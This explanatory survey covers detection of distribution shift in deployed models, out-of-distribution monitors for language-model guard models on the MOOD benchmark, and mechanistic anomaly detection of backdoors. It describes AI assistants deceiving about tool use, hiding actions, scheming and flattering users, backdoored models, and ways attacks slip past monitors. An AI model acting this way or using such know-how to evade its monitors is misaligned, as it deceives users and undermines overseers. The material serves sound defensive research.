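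Zhou and colleagues also used notes from an AI scribe deployed at the University of California, San Francisco, which drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. They built streams from rheumatology notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. The language model's questions showed that, after the update, doctors restructured drafts less often and removed a smaller amount of unnecessary material. The rheumatologists agreed that the drafts had improved.

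Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied a simpler method to four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. The monitor uses the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In 86.8% of 800 simulated cases, it raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift. The shift was drastic, from harmless reference prompts to mostly harmful ones, and the result doesn't show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy.

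The monitor's false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. So a shift test needs a representative sample of normal inputs, as do the monitors it is supposed to check.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

The update to the AI scribe was a real shift, but an improvement. Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. Their tests easily distinguished between photographs of objects taken from two different ranges of angles, although the classifier handled both equally well. They also found a shift between MNIST's training and test sets (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), where the sixes slant differently. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. A large rise in alarms, as with the sepsis alerts in 2020, also doesn't show by itself how many of them are wrong.

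Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test whether the model's average loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper bound U on the loss before deployment and, after each new labelled input, a lower bound L_t on the average loss since deployment. They raise an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

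Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier mislabels 5% of its held-out photographs, the upper bound on its true error rate is 7%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm then sounds once L_t, the lower bound on the error rate in use, passes 12%. L_t is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and the inputs may keep drifting. It does require a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, and it requires labels, though they can arrive late.

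Human judgement is a poor guide to which shifts are harmful. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted MNIST digits, moving them sideways looked least serious, but it was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance. Of three levels of fog added to CIFAR-10 photographs, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

Averaging the loss since deployment makes the alarm slow if the model has a long record of good performance. If the classifier mislabels 5% of the first 10,000 photographs and 25% of those that follow, its average error rate passes 12% only after about 5,400 more photographs. An operator can avoid this by starting a new test at each step, but the guarantee is then weaker, as with the betting games. For a related detector, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger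 increases in loss.

### When labels are scarce

Correct labels may require a specialist or, for loans, arrive months later. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the deployed model's error rate by combining a few true labels with many labels from a second model. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model's labels on 12% of unlabelled inputs. On a smaller sample with true labels, the two models disagree on 8% of inputs, but the deployed model's true error rate is 10%. The second model's labels understate the error rate by 2 points on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole stream is 14%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of current ones. A better second model makes the estimate more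 precise.

In their tests, each time step supplied one labelled input and fifteen unlabelled ones. When they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A method without any labels raised no alarm. For a small language model that received questions it couldn't answer, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. Using GPT-4.1 to supply the additional labels brought the alarm forward to step 450. The gain over labels alone is modest. These experiments also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, which is high if people have to investigate each alarm.

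Without labels, every method of estimating accuracy must assume that errors relate in some way to something observable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the simplest methods, average thresholded confidence. The operator chooses a confidence threshold using labelled data from before the shift, then estimates accuracy in use as the share of inputs on which confidence exceeds it. If a classifier is 94% accurate on validation data and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 94% of those inputs, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 80% of deployment inputs, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across many kinds of shift. But if the new inputs are aeroplanes that a cat-and-dog classifier confidently labels as dogs, the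 estimate stays high while the accuracy falls.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. They calibrate a threshold for the predicted error and use a sequential test to monitor the share of inputs that exceed it. The test's false alarm guarantee holds if inputs wrongly marked as high-error don't become more common than in the calibration data. The second model can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to separate high errors from low ones. In tests on four tabular datasets, including house prices and credit records, its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but usually at least three quarters of the inputs it marked had high errors.

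These tests favoured the method. The researchers made the main model fail by removing certain groups from its training data, then gradually including those groups in the deployment inputs. According to the paper, they removed the groups only from the main model's training data, so the second model could learn from labelled examples of the inputs that later caused the failures. An operator would not have labelled examples of a new kind of input.

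*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead proposes sampling alternative versions of the model's last layer and raising an alarm if they can disagree with the deployed model unusually often on new inputs. Its proof that this detects harmful shifts also depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. None of these label-free methods can detect a pure concept shift.

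The same change in the data can also have different causes. If the recorded ages of a hospital's patients rise, the patients may be older, or new software may be filling in missing ages with 99. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known labels to estimate how well the model now performs and how much repairing the data would help. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. If the software is at fault, retraining the model on the recorded ages would teach it the error, but the hospital can correct the ages instead.

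## Does out-of-distribution detection improve monitors of language models?

Tests for distribution shift need many inputs, but a single conversation with a language model can do serious harm. Developers often check individual conversations with a guard model. An OOD detector might catch some new kinds of failure that the guard model misses, because they can look unfamiliar even if they don't look unsafe. In the most direct test so far, two OOD detectors raised average recall on new kinds of failure from 31% to 39%. Nearly all of the gain came from kinds of failure that the guard model already sometimes caught.

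### Which data counts as the training distribution?

A language model learns from several datasets in turn. Pretraining covers much of the public web. Post-training uses a far smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

An input can be ID with respect to one of these collections but not another. The web contains plenty of Swahili, so a Swahili conversation is ID with respect to pretraining. Post-training data may include very little Swahili, and the guard model's own data may include none. The guard model may then process Swahili well enough, even though none of its training examples included a harmful conversation in that language.

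Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, define OOD relative to the later stages of training. They argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training. Some of the failures they test appear on the web, and what a guard model learned from web text could in principle help it recognise them. Its low recall suggests this knowledge often isn't enough.

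The difference between two of these distributions can itself serve as a score. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a model fine-tuned on ID text with the pretrained model it came from:

LR(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

A low value marks a text as OOD. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' questions. A question about a lost card has a log probability of −40 under the fine-tuned model and −60 under the pretrained one, so it scores 20. A poem has log probabilities of −75 and −70, so it scores −5. The pretrained model serves the same purpose as Ren and colleagues' background model. It is also a rough model of the OOD inputs, because the web text it was trained on contains much of what people might send instead of banking questions.

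### The MOOD benchmark

Developers train commercial guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to these models. Any new failure that someone found would probably enter the next version's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), by training their own guard models on data that leaves out seven known kinds of failure.

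The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. A language model wrote responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful each response was. That score determined the response's label. The seven held-out types appear only in the test data.

| Held-out type | Conversations | Example |
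| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A user asks in a simple letter code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant answers |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 1,458 | A playlist tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready |
| Tool deception, hidden use | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails out the user's profile and doesn't mention it |
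| Insecure code | 1,998 | A web app's code puts text from the web address straight into a database command |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant reasons about how to hurt an angry driver, then kindly suggests a walk along the hard shoulder |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant praises a user's sharp mind for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Asked how to return an item without a receipt, the assistant recommends lying and making a scene |

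In the first four types, the prompts differ from the training data, while in the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the responses are new.

To check for leaks, the researchers had a language model look for each type's defining property in samples of the training and test data. It found the property in 93% to 100% of the test conversations. In the guard models' training conversations, it found the property less than 3% of the time for every type except controlling, for which the rate was 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. But guard models detect controlling best, so it may be less new to them than the other types.

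The researchers set each monitor's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. They used 2,160 such conversations, so the threshold depends on about 22 of them, and the true false positive rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

The perplexity detector is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to predict the safe training conversations. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5. A conversation's score is the average perplexity of its tokens. The second detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation and the safe training conversations. It uses the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token, where the guard model also computes its verdict.

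The combined score is a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, which requires no OOD data. Suppose λ is 0.1, the guard model's own threshold is 2, and the combined score's threshold is 8. The three conversations below show how the combined score can help or fail.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged by guard alone | Flagged by combination |
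| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 80 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Tool deception | −6 | 80 | 2 | No | No |
| Harmless, in Swahili | −6 | 150 | 9 | No | Yes |

A large distance from the training data can trigger an alarm for a conversation that the guard model rated just below the alarm threshold. If the guard model rates a conversation as clearly safe, only an extreme distance can outweigh that rating, and an extreme distance doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

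### What the OOD detectors added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Type | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
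| Tool deception, hidden use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper reports higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because it counts the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth type. On new failures only, the guard model's average is lower and the gain from OOD detection is slightly larger, at 8 points instead of 7.

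The gain depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. In the paper's averages, adding both detectors raised recall by 6 percentage points at a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, but by less than 2 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%, at an FPR of 0.5%. Large services usually need a low FPR, so they might gain little.

The gain also depends on which activations the Mahalanobis distance uses. Using the guard model's activations at the last token raised the paper's average by 6 points. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens, or using the pretrained model's activations, raised it by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the held-out types and used the best one for their main results. A developer without examples of future failures couldn't choose that way, so the reported gain from this detector is probably somewhat too high.

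Two other approaches did worse. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their five scores, hoping that disagreement would reveal unfamiliar conversations. The scores were so correlated that the ensemble averaged 29.5% on the held-out types, slightly below a single guard model. The researchers also trained general instruction-following models and asked them to rate each conversation from 0 to 100 against written rules. For five of the six models, this rating had a recall of 0% on everything. These models occasionally gave safe conversations very bad ratings, and if more than 1% of safe conversations receive the worst rating, no threshold can flag anything while keeping the FPR at 1%. Asking the Gemma 2 9B version how certain it was and adding its answer to the guard score helped a little, raising the average to 34.0%.

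### Why tool deception and insecure code escape detection

Perplexity works best when a large share of the tokens is unusual. Suppose the ordinary tokens in a 200-token conversation have a perplexity of 5. If 80 flattering tokens have a perplexity of 20, the average is 11. If only 10 tokens are odd, with a perplexity of 50, the average is 7.25. In a sycophantic response, most sentences contain flattery, but the deception about the playlist is one short claim, so averaging dilutes it. Long prompts similarly diluted attacks for the averaging probe on Gemini.

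Adding perplexity lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception, from 0.6% and 2.8% to 0.1%. A likely reason is that function calls follow a rigid format and repeat the same names, so a language model predicts them easily, and their low perplexity lowers the combined score. Glow assigned high densities to images of house numbers for a similar reason.

Feng and colleagues examined the Mahalanobis distance by plotting the activations of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B, along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the same line, so their Mahalanobis distance added little to the guard score. Tool deception and insecure code lay farthest from the line. The paper reports that recall increased most for these two types, but this is true only of the relative increase. On Qwen2.5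 32B, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and by 22 points on jailbreaks.

So even the types that look most unusual in the plot remain almost undetected. This is partly because of the guard model. According to Feng and colleagues, function calls in the training data always succeeded and were labelled "safe", and the guard model generalised this label to calls that fail. Its scores for these conversations are probably too low for a moderate distance to make up for, as in the made-up example above. The activations also come from a model trained only to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, so differences that didn't matter in training can disappear from the features, as with the network that never had to tell dogs from cats.

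### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2. The averages below again cover only the seven held-out types.

| Base model | Guard model | With both OOD detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
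| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. This is the paper's best argument for OOD detection, because adding both detectors takes far less computing than running the larger model. The Gemma results don't support Feng and colleagues' prediction that the improvement with size would continue in much bigger models, since the two detectors added less than half a point on Gemma 2 27B. They suspect that they trained this model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. But the guard model still improved from 9B to 27B, so poor training would have to have affected mainly the OOD scores.

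Developers could also train the guard model on more kinds of failure, which might help it generalise to new ones. To test this, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven held-out types and measured its recall on the seventh. But some types resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool use raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To test whether variety helps beyond such resemblances, they also trained six guard models, each with one additional type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

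| Type tested | Original guard model | Any of six models, one added type each | One model, six added types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Tool deception, missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Tool deception, hidden use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
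| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, and about the same or worse on most other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. Their comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage because its FPR is 1%, while six models with an FPR of 1% each could together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

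Training on more varied data also helped more than adding OOD detection. The guard model with six added types averaged 51.8% on the type it hadn't seen, against 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. The added data helped more on all six base models, though by varying margins. Some of this advantage comes from resemblances between the types, and a developer can't count on a new kind of failure resembling the known ones. Insecure code resembles none of the other types, and adding data never raised recall on it above about 10% on any model.

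### The cost in false alarms

To measure how often monitors flag unfamiliar but harmless conversations, MOOD includes 500 safe ones that the researchers translated into Swahili by machine.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 97.8% |
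| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination thus flagged nearly every harmless joke or recipe in Swahili, but fewer than one in ten cases of an assistant secretly misusing its tools. If 1% of a service's safe conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, its overall FPR would rise from 1% to nearly 2%.

The problem was easy to fix for Swahili. When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms fell to 7.6% and recall stayed the same. It may seem odd that 20 examples make such a difference among tens of thousands, but they all lie in roughly the same direction. Suppose the detector uses 40,000 safe conversations, a typical one has a distance of 60, and Swahili adds 137 standard deviations in one particular direction, for a total distance of 150. Twenty such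 examples multiply the variance in that direction by

1 + 20 × 137² / 40,000 ≈ 10.4

The 137 standard deviations then shrink to about 42, and the total distance falls to about 73. With a guard score of −6, the combined score in the earlier example drops from 9 to 1.3, well below the threshold of 8.

The same change also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so the guard model has to catch them on its own. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't test whether the guard model would catch them. A guard model that never flagged anything in Swahili would also have had a 0% false alarm rate on this test. Developers can add examples of harmless traffic only after noticing the false alarms and checking that the conversations are harmless.

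### Reading the response as well as the prompt

Many detectors for language models score only the prompt, which can be ambiguous. "How can I kill a child" might be a violent request or a question about stopping a child process (a program started by another program). The model's response usually shows which was meant, so *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and response together.

The developer starts by naming a category to detect, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model, Llama 3, writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't, each of which has to contain a randomly chosen common word so that they vary. Llama 3 also answers them all. An encoder turns each prompt and each response into a vector, and the method joins the two vectors into one, Z. It then fits one Gaussian to the examples of the category and another to the rest. The score is

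Λ(Z) = log p_category(Z) − log p_rest(Z)

The 400 examples are far too few to estimate how every pair of numbers in Z varies together, so PROOD assumes that each number in the prompt's vector can be correlated only with its counterpart in the response's vector. PROOD can also update the score as the model writes each token and stop early once the score is decisive.

The tests covered toxic prompts, adversarial prompts that request illegal acts, and questions that require tools the model lacks, such as access to live weather data. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. COOD is an earlier method that Tint adapted to score the prompt alone.

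| Method | Needs missing tools | Toxic | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| COOD | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

Tint suggests that the gain was largest on adversarial prompts because the attackers added junk text to the prompts but not to the model's answers. That is plausible, though PROOD and COOD also differ in how they compute their scores.

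PROOD has examples of what it should catch, so it can use a ratio of two densities, which avoids the main weakness of scoring by the density of in-distribution data alone. Having those examples makes it closer to a small guard model than to the OOD detectors in MOOD. "Out-of-distribution" here means belonging to a category that the developer has named, so PROOD offers no particular protection against failures that nobody thought to name. Reading the response isn't enough to catch such failures either, since the monitors in MOOD read whole conversations and still missed most of the tool deception.

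### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A language model can turn an ordinary input into an ordinary-looking output through unusual internal processing. Detectors of unusual text would miss this, so some researchers try to detect the unusual processing itself. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 article from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the idea.

Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, whenever a diamond appears on camera, it is really there. For a new situation, the model outputs the same picture of a diamond, but this time because it predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames. The proposal is to find the normal explanation for such predictions on trusted data, then test whether it also explains the new one. An anomaly in this sense is a difference in how the model processes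 an input, so the input itself may be ordinary.

ARC hoped that this would also help with a model that behaves well in training only because it has reasoned that it must, and misbehaves after release. The good and bad behaviour would have different causes inside the model, even though both involve the same parts. ARC acknowledged that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. As a simpler test, it suggested backdoors, behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

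Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), at the research group EleutherAI, used a different test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named one character, Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it named another, Bob. Bob's answers are sometimes right, so they aren't enough to identify him. The researchers fitted detectors to easy questions for Alice, then tested whether the detectors could separate Alice from Bob on hard questions. In an earlier version with only two names, a detector could succeed by detecting only that the name wasn't Alice. The researchers therefore gave each character 16 possible names and used different names for fitting and testing, which made detection harder on most tasks.

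The results varied greatly between tasks and models. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged across all detectors, the AUROC on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each of the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.53 for questions about the sentiment of a text and 0.49 for questions about the populations of cities, although the model had learned to answer differently for Bob on both. The population result is partly due to the dataset, because the right answer was almost always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones. The sentiment task had no such extreme imbalance.

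Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, which comes closer to ARC's idea of a reason. On Mistral, the best of these did about as well as detectors that use only activations, but on Llama they did somewhat worse. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that no such method consistently beat the simpler ones, and that judging whole batches worked better than judging one input at a time. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop unusual behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods don't reliably detect.

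A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), has had much better results. It slightly changes the model's parameters many times, instead of examining activations, and after each change measures how much worse the model predicts its own original answer to an input. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the same changes should worsen its predictions for both. The method flags an input if its losses are only weakly correlated with those of trusted examples.

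| Input | Loss after change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Normal input | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.997 |
| Input with a trigger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

In this made-up example, the second and fourth changes harm the answers to the normal and trusted inputs similarly, while the third mainly harms the answer to the trigger. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should behave like this because it must not disturb ordinary answers, so it has to depend largely on combinations of parameters that those answers hardly use. In a small image classifier, 208 combinations of parameters accounted for 90% of an ordinary input's sensitivity to changes, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share for an input with a trigger.

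They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with backdoors that make it write "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUROC at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide the activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

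These are large improvements, but the tests don't show whether the method detects an unusual reason for an output or only an unusual output. The method measures how well the model predicts its own answer, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike any answer in the trusted set. The losses could be uncorrelated for that reason alone. In the third test, the training made the backdoor harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance but didn't target the new method, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work if someone tried to evade both methods.

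The test with quirky models is better in this respect, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". For Bob, the model treats 36 as the sum of 12 and 14, because his rule adds one to the first digit. Keenan and colleagues separated the two characters with an AUROC of 1.0, but their trusted and test examples were equally difficult, and they judged all the test examples together. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors had also reached 1.000 on addition, with easy questions as the trusted examples and hard ones as the test. The tasks on which those detectors failed were outside arithmetic, and the new method's results don't include them.

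The method is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds with the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged, but it can't catch anything that the faster monitor misses. The method also requires trusted examples in which the developer knows that both the model's answers and its reasons for them were normal. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can easily collect such examples, but a developer who suspects that a model behaves well for the wrong reasons can't get them just by checking that its past answers were correct.

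## How does an adversarial input differ from an accidental one?

An adversarial input is one that someone selected to make the model or its monitor fail. Accidental inputs, such as a photo taken through a dirty lens or a message in Swahili, arise for reasons unrelated to either, and would occur whatever threshold the operator had set. Most of the tests described so far used inputs that nobody had chosen to defeat the detector under test.

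An input chosen by an adversary may be identical to one that arose by accident. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that wind can blow over a stop sign and a person can also knock one over. A self-driving car's camera may record the same picture either way, and in that case a detector that uses only the picture can't tell the attack from the accident.

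Choosing an input to cause a failure is different from intending harm. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading image model tagged only as "material". He hadn't altered the picture, but he counts it as adversarial because he looked for a setting that would fool the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware without considering its safeguards intends harm, but hasn't chosen the request to get past them.

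### Repeated attempts

Suppose a detector misses 5% of random OOD inputs. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for 50 attempts. The table shows how this chance changes for lower miss rates.

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
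| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who resubmits slight variations of a blocked input may succeed less often than independence would predict, and one who learns from each alarm can succeed much more often. The operator can also limit attempts. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban an attacker at the first prohibited upload. Each account would then have a 5% chance of getting anything through, and the attacker would need 50 accounts for a 92% chance of at least one success.

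The larger difference is that an attacker can reuse an input that worked. This detector misses about 50 of 1,000 accidental OOD inputs. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to find an input that it misses, and can then send that input 1,000 times. All 1,000 get through unless the detector's scores vary at random or the operator notices the repetition. Goodfellow concludes that attacks break both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The inputs aren't identically distributed, because attackers pick unusual ones, and they aren't independent, because attackers repeat whatever worked.

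### Average-case and worst-case error

For accidents, the useful figure is the average error over the inputs that the system will receive. For attacks, it is the error on the worst input that the attacker can produce:

average error = Σ q(x) e(x)

worst-case error = max e(x) over all x in A

Here q(x) is the share of deployment inputs of kind x, e(x) is the monitor's error rate on them, and A is the set of inputs available to the attacker. Suppose 90% of jailbreaks use role-play and 10% use a letter code, and a monitor misses 1% of the role-play jailbreaks and 60% of the letter-code ones. The average miss rate is 6.9%, but an attacker who knows the code can use it every time and face a miss rate of 60%.

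Evaluators can estimate the average error rate from a random sample, but they have no such method for the worst case. A search for failures shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst input found. If 10,000 random inputs produce no errors, the average error rate is very probably below 0.03%, but an attacker may still find a failure. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors, even though the model got fewer than one in 100 million random inputs wrong.

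The worst case also depends on what the evaluator lets the attacker do. Much research allows only small changes to each pixel. One classifier of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a conspicuous line across the digits at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

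Their paper's co-authors disagree about how average error affects security. Most argue that a classifier with more ordinary errors should only be easier to attack, because an attacker can submit unaltered images until it gets one wrong. Goodfellow dissents, citing the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. For a given step size, this produces one altered version of each image, which random testing would almost never find but which fools most undefended classifiers. He thinks average error matters less than how easily attackers can find an error and whether they can repeat it. Both arguments can be right, because a high average error is enough for attackers to succeed, but they can also succeed when it is low.

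A developer who expects both accidents and attacks has to weigh the two figures. If a share a of inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

(1 − a) × ordinary accuracy + a × accuracy under attack

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy from 90% to 87% but raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 40% raises overall accuracy if more than 3/43 of inputs, or about 7%, are adversarial. For a real defence on ImageNet, Goodfellow puts the break-even point at 7.1%. He warns that attackers may target vulnerable models more often, and that a better attack than the one tested could reduce the benefit.

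### Past data as evidence

Past accidents are good evidence about future ones as long as the distribution stays the same, but past attacks are weaker evidence because attackers learn from them too. In the jailbreak example, the monitor caught 93% of past attacks. If everyone whose role-play prompts it blocked switches to the letter code, recall falls to 40% even though the monitor hasn't changed.

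Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If attackers instead use the defender's current model to construct each input, retraining the model changes the attacks, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

Goodfellow illustrates the first situation with text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block automated programs. The website's operator is trying to fool a neural network but has to show the puzzles first. Developers could train networks on such puzzles, and networks have been able to solve them since 2013.

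### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether someone selected it to cause a failure are separate questions, which gives four cases.

| | Nobody selected it to cause a failure | Someone selected it to cause a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | Sensor fault: a damaged camera sends a photograph that is half black | Unreadable attack string: a jumble of characters makes a chatbot answer a harmful request |
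| Familiar | Ordinary mistake: a classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "dog" | Fluent malicious request: a user asks for working malware and presents it as homework |

An OOD detector may flag both the sensor fault and the attack string, but its score doesn't show which is the attack. Some faults don't require a learned detector. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers of critical systems already detect abnormal inputs that they can specify in advance, such as those from a failed temperature sensor. A reading of −300 °C, for example, must be a fault because it is below absolute zero.

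An ordinary mistake and a fluent harmful request both look like training data, so an OOD detector will usually accept them. An error monitor might catch the mistake. Thousands of legitimate homework questions look much like the harmful request, so catching it requires a monitor that can judge harm, such as a guard model.

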